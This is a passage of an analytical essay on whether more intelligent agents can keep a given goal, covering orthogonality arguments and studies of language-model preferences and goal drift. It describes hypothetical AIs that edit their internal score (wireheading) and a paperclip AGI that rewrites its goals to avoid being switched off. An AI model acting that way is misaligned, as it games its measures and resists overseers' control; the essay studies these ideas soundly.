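Another of Armstrong's examples is harder for the thesis to accommodate. An agent wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. Suppose it reasons with a consistent formal system S₁ at intelligence level 1, a stronger consistent system S₂ at level 2, and so on. At level 1 it wants to prove the Gödel statement of S₂. It can't, because even S₂ cannot prove that statement and S₁ is weaker. When the agent reaches level 2, its goal instead requires a proof of the Gödel statement of S₃, which it also can't prove. The goal is worded the same way at both levels, but the agent is now trying to prove a different statement.

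The agent could instead keep its original target. It might succeed at level 3 if S₃ includes the assumption that S₂ is consistent, since the Gödel statement of S₂ follows from that assumption. But it would no longer want to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A more intelligent agent can keep the wording of this goal or its target, but not both. If having the same goal requires both, a more intelligent agent cannot have this one even for a moment, and the upscalability thesis as the commenter stated it, without exceptions, is false. If either is enough, this example does not refute the thesis, because an agent can have a goal that it cannot achieve.

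Requiring a goal to keep both its wording and its target is strict but not absurd. A woman who wants to survive can keep both as she becomes more intelligent, since the "I" in her goal still refers to her.

Few people want anything like a proof of their future self's Gödel statement, so a defender loses little by excluding such goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assume that Bostrom wrote "more or less" to exclude paradoxes of this kind, not to set ethical limits. A critic needs examples of more ordinary goals. One commenter on Armstrong's draft argued that anyone who denies orthogonality is claiming that most goals are inconsistent in the same way, but less visibly. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) considers self-referential contradictions and some possible sources of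 less visible ones, including physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation.

### Goals that rest on a mistake

Greater intelligence should make an agent better at spotting its own errors, and some goals seem to depend on errors. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. They think it might abandon the goal.

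An AI that wants as many souls as possible in heaven might abandon that goal if greater intelligence led it to doubt that heaven exists, but it wouldn't have to. It can still rank a world with more souls in heaven above a world with fewer. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that heaven exists, and it can pay for a mission that would send 5,000 souls there if so. The mission is worth 5,000 × 0.000001 = 0.005 expected souls, and everything else the AI could do is worth nothing. It would therefore keep paying for missions while being almost sure that they were useless. If it became completely certain that there was no heaven, it could still have the goal, but all its options would be worth the same and the goal would give it no reason to choose any of them over the others.

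People who lose their faith rarely behave like this. Perhaps they wanted heaven partly as a means to something else, such as seeing their dead relatives again, or perhaps human final goals depend on beliefs in a way that a fixed utility function does not. Either way, the example is about how people change and does not rule out a more intelligent agent having the old goal.

A discovery can change what an agent does without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. After proving the conjecture, the AI would pursue only the first thing, but it would still have the same conditional goal. It might then delete the unused half of that goal to save memory.

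Defenders of the upscalability thesis treat wireheading as a case where the observer was mistaken about the AI's goal. Suppose an AI seems to want to clean up a river, and keeps an internal score of its progress. When it becomes more intelligent, it finds that it can edit the score directly and loses interest in the river. An agent that wanted a clean river would see no point in editing the score, because the edit would not make the river cleaner. So the AI wanted a high score all along, and it cleaned the river only because it did not yet know an easier way to get one.

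Confused goals are harder to assess. The philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives the example of a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips less than 20 nanometres long. An agent that could only make ordinary paperclips might never notice the conflict. A more intelligent agent that could make tiny ones would have to resolve it, and could do so in more than one way. But if a goal has to be a consistent ranking, the less intelligent agent never had one that covered tiny paperclips, so the more intelligent agent has no such goal to lose. If goals can be inconsistent, the more intelligent agent could have the same inconsistent goal and be unable to decide whether to make tiny paperclips.

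### An agent that rewrites its own goal

Miller and colleagues also describe an agent that gives up most of its goal without having been mistaken about it. The agent is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that starts out below human level and cares only about paperclips. It makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more of them. At about human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they would know that. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it expects this to result in more paperclips. Later it gives a third of the weight each to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity, so that other people will not fear it. It also makes its code easier to read, as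 evidence that the changes are real. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

A simple game shows how an AI can benefit from such a change. The AI wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward if she does. Her cooperation is worth 10 to the AI, and it loses 3 by giving her the reward. Once she has cooperated, the AI does better by keeping the reward. Alice can predict this, so she refuses, and the AI gets 0. But suppose Alice can see that the AI has changed its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises. The AI will now give her the reward, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. Alice therefore cooperates, and the AI gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its original utility function.

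An AI would usually change its utility function in this way only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to be an improvement according to its present utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. Bostrom had already allowed for such cases when he discussed why an agent might change its final goals. His reasons include making commitments credible, responding to others' preferences about the agent's goals, and wanting to become a certain kind of agent, such as one motivated by compassion.

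How much the AI changes depends on its competitors. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has no need to change, and Miller and colleagues say the full orthogonality thesis applies. If there are a few other powerful agents, it changes somewhat. Miller and colleagues also imagine a universe in which many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources and any AI that falls slightly behind dies. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other AIs, for example by being a trustworthy ally. If a higher p brings more resources, each AI has to match its rivals or die, and p approaches 1. The AIs would all keep more of their original goals if they could agree on a maximum p, but each would be tempted to cheat. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function.

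A series of changes to an agent's goals can also end in disaster by its original standards, even if each change looks sensible when it is made. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a utility function that gives half the weight to each. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it demands that they adopt its goals. If they fight, they can expect 30 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. If they give in, there will be 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared function, fighting is worth 30 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. The first AI now hates paperclips, although by its original standards fighting was worth 30 and giving in was worth nothing. It could have prevented this by resolving at the start never to make a further change that was worse by its original standards, but its ally would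 then have had less reason to trust it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example of a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI, which orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal of maximising them.

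These examples count only against Miller and colleagues' strong version of orthogonality, which covers every environment. Arbital's strong form is a different claim, because it compares agents with different motives rather than agents in different environments. Upscalability requires only one possible agent, so one environment where a superintelligent paperclip maximiser has no serious rivals is enough. The examples do show that a particular agent might not keep its goal as it became more intelligent, even if it understood that goal perfectly and made every decision to achieve it.

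### Future Tuesdays and moral insight

Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are a convention. If his preference is nevertheless irrational, greater intelligence might lead him to give it up.

A moral realist, who thinks that some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants, can extend this argument to paperclips. An agent far more intelligent than any human would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and also that happiness is worth pursuing for its own sake and paperclips are not. We expect such an agent to discover difficult mathematical truths, so it would be strange if it missed the truths about value.

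Bostrom's reply that the Tuesday man could still be an excellent planner weakens the comparison with mathematics. An agent that gets its sums wrong will run out of wire for its paperclips, but an agent can be indifferent to happiness without predicting or planning any worse.

Petersen thinks the Tuesday man would fail even by Bostrom's standard. He takes an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense has the same indifference and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. If the anaesthetic costs £200 and the thugs cost £500, she might as well pay for the anaesthetic. Petersen concludes that her final goal changes twice a week, which violates Bostrom's principle that agents have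 reason to preserve their goals.

He seems right about Hortense, but her trouble comes from preferences that reverse every Tuesday, and a paperclip maximiser's preferences don't reverse like that. Street also describes a coherent version of the case, in which a person changes every seven days and doesn't mind pain while the change lasts. That person could plan for painful Tuesdays without inner conflict. So a more intelligent Hortense would have reason to get rid of her conflict, but the example doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have strange preferences about Tuesdays.

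The realist's argument would be much stronger if moral knowledge always moved people to act. Häggström identifies three claims that this stronger argument needs, which he collectively calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that learns it will act on it. If all three are true, then above some level of intelligence no agent is a paperclip maximiser, unless maximising paperclips is moral. This would refute upscalability for every goal that conflicts with morality, however the more intelligent agent came to exist. The malaria researcher's goal presumably doesn't conflict with morality, so the argument wouldn't rule it out.

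Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can override that motivation.

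Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. Strong internalists accept that there could be amoralists, people who write excellent papers on ethics but don't care about acting ethically. They deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine moral judgement. In the same way, they would say that a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not make it any less dangerous.

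This seems a good reply to internalists who think the amoralist lacks only the motivation. Someone who thinks the amoralist also fails to understand some fact can say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand it. They would then have to show that missing this fact makes an agent worse at predicting and planning in general. Otherwise an agent could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and still miss it.

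### Reflecting on one's goals

Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, as Bostrom defines it, from the general intelligence that humans have. A generally intelligent agent can reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life and decide to do something else. An agent much more intelligent than us should be able to do the same. This argument does not rely on a gap in anyone's moral knowledge.

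Müller and Cannon see only a few ways to resist this conclusion. One could say that intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals, that they could but wouldn't, that they would reflect on them but never revise them, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. They object that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it ended up with, but he doubts that it would often revise them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Since it has not yet changed its mind, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and so it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

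The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above maximising paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the ordinary kind, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

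Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also think that killing everyone has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. It seems arbitrary to allow the AI the first kind of thought but not the second.

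Häggström replies that the AI can consider all of these thoughts without accepting them all. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing everyone would not change the number of wins, then the claim that it has negative utility is also false. If "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the AI can agree that the killings would have negative utility and still not care.

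Humans do revise their goals, so a defender of the thesis has to explain why a superintelligence might not. Dung suggests that its final goal might be like the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't reason their way out of. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are unsure what those goals are, and doubts whether people have final goals at all. These explanations are speculative, but the defender needs only one superintelligence that wouldn't revise its goals.

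Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. Their objection therefore does not refute upscalability under Bostrom's definition of intelligence. It does show that some agents with general intelligence would change their goals. To show that all of them would, one would have to prove that an agent cannot think well about other things unless it would also give up certain goals.

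The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer to claiming this. According to Dung, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might damage its other abilities. But Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, and Dung adds that being good at recognising what is right is not the same as wanting to do it.

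### Philosophical ability

In the discussion of Armstrong's draft, one commenter suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability, meaning skill at confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that this ability might reliably lead agents to decide that some particular goal is the right one. All agents above that level would then have the same goal. The commenter claimed only that nobody knew enough about philosophy to dismiss this possibility, without claiming to know that it was true.

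Armstrong replied that nobody knew enough to think it likely either. He asked whether the suggestion would sound as plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability", and what made philosophy different.

The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do. Among the minds we know of or can clearly reason about, those that can improve their decision-making through philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. Humans do both, while animals and narrow AIs do neither. A single ability might explain this. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

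Another commenter objected that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, but avoiding arbitrary goals does not. An agent that wants paperclips wouldn't get more of them by switching to a less arbitrary goal. Some agents might care about the quality of their own goals, but they could care about different qualities and so settle on different goals.

The first commenter thought that refusing to reconsider its goals might put an agent at a disadvantage. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already inside, and so usually gets only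 a thousand dollars. If it knows beforehand that it will face the problem, it can do better by first making itself an agent that takes only the closed box. But it would change only as far as its old theory recommended, so it would still do badly with predictors that had made their predictions before the change. An agent that rethought decision theory from the beginning might do better. If only agents that also rethink their goals can do this, agents that never question their goals will fall behind.

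This may limit how far such an agent could improve itself. An agent above that limit might still have the same goal, since someone who already knew the better decision theory could build a paperclip maximiser that used it from the start. That would be impossible only if philosophical ability were necessary for being highly intelligent, not just for becoming so, and if it changed the goals of every agent that had it.

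Armstrong also responded to a related argument, that because some decision theories are better than others, one overall system might be objectively best. He pointed out that some sets of mathematical axioms are worse than others because they contradict themselves, but that doesn't mean there is a best set. He added that philosophers had made progress on how to make better decisions given a goal, but none on how to have better goals. He still counted the argument as a little evidence against his view. That seems fair, since a correlation among the few kinds of minds we know is weak evidence about all possible minds.

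### Goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen argues that complex goals might make an agent ethical without any special moral insight. He points out that the instruction to maximise paperclips does not settle whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper, or clips in a computer simulation. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal was.

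Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal, though this sounds impossible. If an agent revises its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, it has merely switched goals. On Petersen's account, the agent tries to make all its beliefs and desires fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. This gives it a standard for improving its goal without giving it another goal.

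Coherence alone would not make the AI ethical. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds that a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Because software can be copied, there is no sharp line between an AI's future self, its copy and its descendant, so the AI will want all of them to share its goals. Petersen thinks it must also see that its designers aimed it at their own goals. It will therefore consider their intentions when working out what its goal is, and will try to make useful paperclips. There is no sharp line between the designers and other people either, so it will end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

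The step from successors to designers is the weakest. An AI has reason to care what its successors want, because they can help achieve its present goal. It has no similar reason to adopt the purposes of whoever made it. Similarly, people still drink diet cola even when they know that a liking for sweet food helped our ancestors get enough calories.

Petersen is cautious about his conclusion. He allows that a simple goal might not need learning, for example if someone specified a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size. He also allows that a superintelligence with such a goal would be as dangerous as Bostrom fears. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. A long argument can have a probability this low even if each step is plausible. For example, six independent steps with an 82% chance each have about a 30% chance of all being true.

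Even if every step is right, his argument concerns agents that have to work out a goal from an incomplete specification. The upscalability thesis is about an agent that already has the goal. Bostrom suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motivations and keep some of them after enhancement, though either the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. A copy of the malaria researcher would not need anyone to write down what counts as an infection, but it would still have to decide cases she had never considered, such as infections in simulated people. It might do so by asking what other people want. Another agent could agree with her about everything she had considered and settle the remaining cases without consulting anyone.

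## Whether the more intelligent agent can be built in practice

Even if a far more intelligent agent could have the goal of ending malaria, someone would still have to build it. This would be fairly easy if AI systems were like the satnav, whose goal anyone can replace. But developers train most modern systems instead of assembling them from parts, and any goals a system acquires in training may be hard to separate from its skills.

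### The cost of a planner that accepts any goal

*Orthogonality is expensive* describes a fully separated AI as having three parts: a world model that predicts the result of each action, a reward function that ranks the results, and a planner that searches for the action with the best predicted result. The post contrasts this design with model-free reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a system until it directly outputs either good actions or estimates of how good each action is.

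Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimisers, which work out the best response when a problem arises, from amortised optimisers, which apply a fixed function they learned earlier. Humans seem to do some of both.

Suppose a robot has to reach the loading bay of a warehouse with 100 squares. A direct optimiser that looks six moves ahead, with four directions for each move, compares 4^6 = 4,096 routes before every step. An amortised optimiser can store the best direction from each square in a table with 100 entries and then look up its next move. If it must also be able to reach any other square, it needs a table for each destination, or 10,000 entries. If its goal could be to visit any set of squares, there would be 2^100 possible goals, or about 10^30, and it could not store a table for each. A robot that accepts any goal therefore has to do a lot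 of planning as it goes, while a robot with one goal can plan in advance. The specialised robot also never has to learn facts that don't affect its job, such as which shelves hold paint.

Suppose the owners want a more intelligent robot with the same goal for a much larger warehouse. The old table covers only 100 squares and contains no reference to a loading bay. If the loading bay is also the nearest exit, the table would be the same for a robot whose goal was to reach the nearest exit. The owners can't take the goal out of the old robot and install it in a new one. They could train the new robot with the same reward, but it might learn to head for an exit instead.

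This is more of a problem for copying a goal from one learned system to another than for upscalability, which allows a different design for each goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* applies its argument only to "orthogonality at runtime", a single AI's ability to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. If the owners know they want a robot that goes to the loading bay, they can build a large specialised one that never switches goals. They have the most difficulty when they don't know exactly what the old system's goal was.

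A commenter on the post suggested that an AI might have to give up part of its original goal to become more intelligent. That could happen if the training that improved its skills also changed its goal. Whether another method could improve the skills without changing the goal is an engineering question that the cost argument does not settle.

A theoretical result also makes learned systems look less different from separated ones. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract this model from the agent's behaviour. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. A sufficiently general system therefore contains something like the world model of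 a separated design, and engineers could in principle reuse it for a new goal. But the result does not provide a way to recover the agent's own goal.

### Knowledge and values that develop together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that an intelligence without built-in values would be hopelessly inefficient. An animal that has evolved to dislike bitter tastes can spit out a poisonous berry without calculating the consequences of eating it. Heylighen calls this kind of mechanism a "vicarious selector", a term from Donald Campbell, because it does in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by eliminating the animal.

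Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire values indirectly, from text that people wrote, which contains human values as well as facts. Those values help the models concentrate on what is relevant. An AI whose intelligence was separate from its values would face the frame problem, which Heylighen describes as a combinatorial explosion of possibilities to consider. With just 100 yes-or-no variables, a computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Heylighen concludes that no physical system could compute a realistic utility function.

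This is a good argument against an agent that scores every possible outcome, but the malaria researcher doesn't do that. She ignores nearly everything about the world and still works towards her goal. A more intelligent agent could use the same shortcuts, or better ones.

Knowing what is relevant to a goal also doesn't require having the goal. A detective can know what a burglar would notice about a house without wanting to rob it. Heylighen himself says that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no autonomous goals. A model that can help a charity raise money and help a company sell shoes can use its knowledge of human values for different goals. It is closer than the warehouse robot to a planner that accepts any goal, though it isn't one.

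His argument is more convincing about which AIs people are likely to build. Developers who trained a paperclip maximiser on human writing would probably also give it many human values, which they would then have to remove or override.

### Competition between agents

Another argument against orthogonality, made in an essay on LessWrong, is that some goals have a systematic advantage among agents that have to survive, improve themselves and compete in rich environments. These goals involve intelligence, keeping options open and understanding more of the world. The author accepts that very strange minds are possible, but doubts that an agent under these pressures would keep a goal as empty as making paperclips.

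One critic replied that of course competition favours some goals over others, and that orthogonality never implied otherwise. In the critic's view, the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, if necessary in a universe with no competing agents. The essayist considered this last condition the important part of the reply, so the two were partly arguing about different claims.

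An agent that values intelligence and keeping its options open for their own sake might have only a small advantage over a paperclip maximiser, which would probably seek both anyway because of instrumental convergence. But if the first kind of agent multiplies even 1% faster in each generation, then after 1,000 generations it will have gained on paperclip maximisers by a factor of about 21,000. Paperclip maximisers would then be rare unless they had started with an enormous lead.

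This calculation assumes that the competition lasts 1,000 generations. An agent that disposed of all its rivals early could keep its goal without being at a disadvantage later. One reader of a draft of the essay thought the whole dispute depended on whether such an agent could exist and keep its goal stable. The reader thought this was possible for a narrow goal that was easy to specify, although someone might attack the project before it was finished. The reader didn't think it was possible for every goal, because some goals contain hidden contradictions.

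Even if competition selected agents that valued intelligence, their goals might differ from one another. Another commenter pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are many kinds of mathematics to pursue. Two agents that wanted only to understand more could still do very different things with the same resources.

### Building a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goal has reason to build a more intelligent successor that shares it, but it may not know how. People do not know how to guarantee that an AI much more intelligent than they are will have the goals they intend. This is called the alignment problem, and an AI of roughly human ability might face it with its own successor. Someone on LessWrong asked why an AI wouldn't decide against building a more intelligent AI for the same reasons that people have for distrusting one. If it did, the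 difficulty of alignment would slow down AI self-improvement.

How much the risk of building a successor with a different goal would slow an AI down depends on what the AI had to gain. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make a million paperclips by itself. A more intelligent successor would make 100 million if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. If p is the chance that it would share the goal, building it would yield an expected 100p million paperclips, so the AI should build it whenever p is above 1%, even if there is a 98% chance of ending up with no paperclips.

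An AI with a more modest goal should be much more cautious. Suppose the robot librarian has a 90% chance of keeping its library in order, and a successor would have a 99% chance if it had the same goal and no chance if it had a different one. The librarian should build the successor only if p, the probability that the successor has the same goal, is above 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. The difficulty of alignment would therefore be a much weaker restraint on AIs that have more to gain from greater intelligence.

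Competition would weaken the case for caution. If a rival is about to build its own successor and take most of the metal, the paperclip maximiser might expect to make only 100,000 paperclips by waiting. It should then build its successor whenever p is above 0.1%.

An AI might also find the problem easier than people do. It might have a simpler goal, or be able to run copies of itself on faster computers instead of designing a new mind. A faster copy would have the same goal, at least at first. But a trained AI might understand its own workings no better than its developers do, and a faster copy would be only a limited improvement.

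One participant in the discussion thought it implausible that an AI could be clever enough to be dangerous but too stupid to see that its successor might have different goals. Another replied that the AI in charge of a slightly more capable system might itself be quite limited and could miss mistakes in the new system's goals, especially as nobody can say precisely what successful alignment would be. The mistakes could then remain or grow as the systems became more capable, without any sudden change.

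The second participant seems right that we can't count on AIs to stop themselves. An AI would have to notice the problem, care about its present goal and have some control over whether anyone built the successor, which human developers currently decide. If an AI did refuse to build a successor, this would show that it didn't know how to pass on its goal, but it wouldn't rule out a more intelligent agent having that goal.

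### Preferences in larger language models

Experiments on language models provide indirect evidence on these questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

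The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time. When these curves predict a model's other choices well, its preferences are close to a consistent ranking.

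The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also gave fewer circular answers (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x). For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. More capable models had preferences more similar to one another's, possibly because developers train them on much of the same text. They were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles the tendency to preserve one's goals that Bostrom describes, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

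If small models differ in their preferences and large models mostly share theirs, at least some large models must have different preferences from smaller ones. This is evidence about what current training methods tend to produce, but it doesn't refute upscalability, because the researchers compared finished models and did not try to build a large model with a particular small model's preferences. Even if every large model so far preferred parrots to kayaks, it could still be possible to build one that preferred kayaks.

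Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences directly. They simulated a citizens' assembly with members based on census data, then retrained the model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. The experiment slightly supports upscalability, since it suggests that developers can give a model preferences it wouldn't otherwise have had. It doesn't show that they could do this for any preferences they liked, or for a model far more intelligent than a human.

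In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern holds when choices have consequences. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it chose. Preferences again became stronger and more consistent as capability increased. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

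The models had largely similar preferences about which kinds of question to answer, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Their preferences about professional tasks were less similar, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6. On these tasks, models of similar capability tended to have similar preferences, which suggests that preferences change as models become more capable. However, the models came from ten providers and differed in many ways besides capability, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability.

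### Whether the preferences are goals

A model can give consistent answers without pursuing anything for its own sake. A person may always say that they prefer opera to football, yet never go to the opera. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that language models state with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. It predicts that the two will often diverge, as they do in people, because models learn from text full of human inconsistencies. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are still hypothetical. A model told that it is controlling a runaway trolley has little reason to believe it.

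Their own design avoids this objection, but even a real choice may not reveal a final goal. A model that avoids long sorting tasks might be following a habit from training. Similarly, people who always take the lift don't usually want lift rides for their own sake.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back for checking. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. It was told that these were competition entries and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of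 the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models judged which piece of writing was better without knowing which outcome was attached to it.

If the preferences had no effect, the high-ranked outcome should win about half the time. It won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the prompt simply urged the models to make an effort, the result beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of better work.

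When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor. This suggests that the models responded to some consequences and didn't simply disbelieve in the sponsor. The experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking need not motivate a model. It is weaker evidence that the models had no goals, since a model might have a goal without connecting it to the quality of a translation.

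This matters for upscalability because the thesis starts with an agent that already has a goal. If a small model has only a habit of choosing one answer over another, it may have no goal to scale up. In that case, a larger model that answers differently has not lost a goal.

### Consistency in larger models

Another possibility is that a larger model has no steady goal, whatever it says it prefers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failure. They ran models many times on the same questions and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that goes the same way on every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

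incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 40%. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, so its incoherence is 75%. The larger model has less than half the total error and its answers vary less, but it is more incoherent by this measure because squared bias fell proportionally more than variance.

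Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

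These results are compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. A model could rank 500 outcomes in a perfectly consistent order and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long programming task. But the results suggest that a larger system might fail to pursue the smaller system's goal because it can't stick to any goal for long enough. Engineers may be able to reduce this problem. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. However, an agent acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

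The measure also can't detect a model's own goals, because it compares the model's answers with those the researchers count as correct. A model could have a stable goal unrelated to the questions. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, and worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a highly capable model towards a badly chosen target.

### Goals that developers give in words

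Developers usually give language models a goal by writing it in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well four models keep such a goal while running a simulated investment fund. They told the models either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then sent news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but never told the models to switch. They measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

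All four models drifted. With a simple instruction to maximise profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. Greater capability therefore increased drift in one setting and reduced it in another. The models seemed to drift mainly because they imitated their own earlier behaviour, but Arike and colleagues consider their evidence for this only suggestive.

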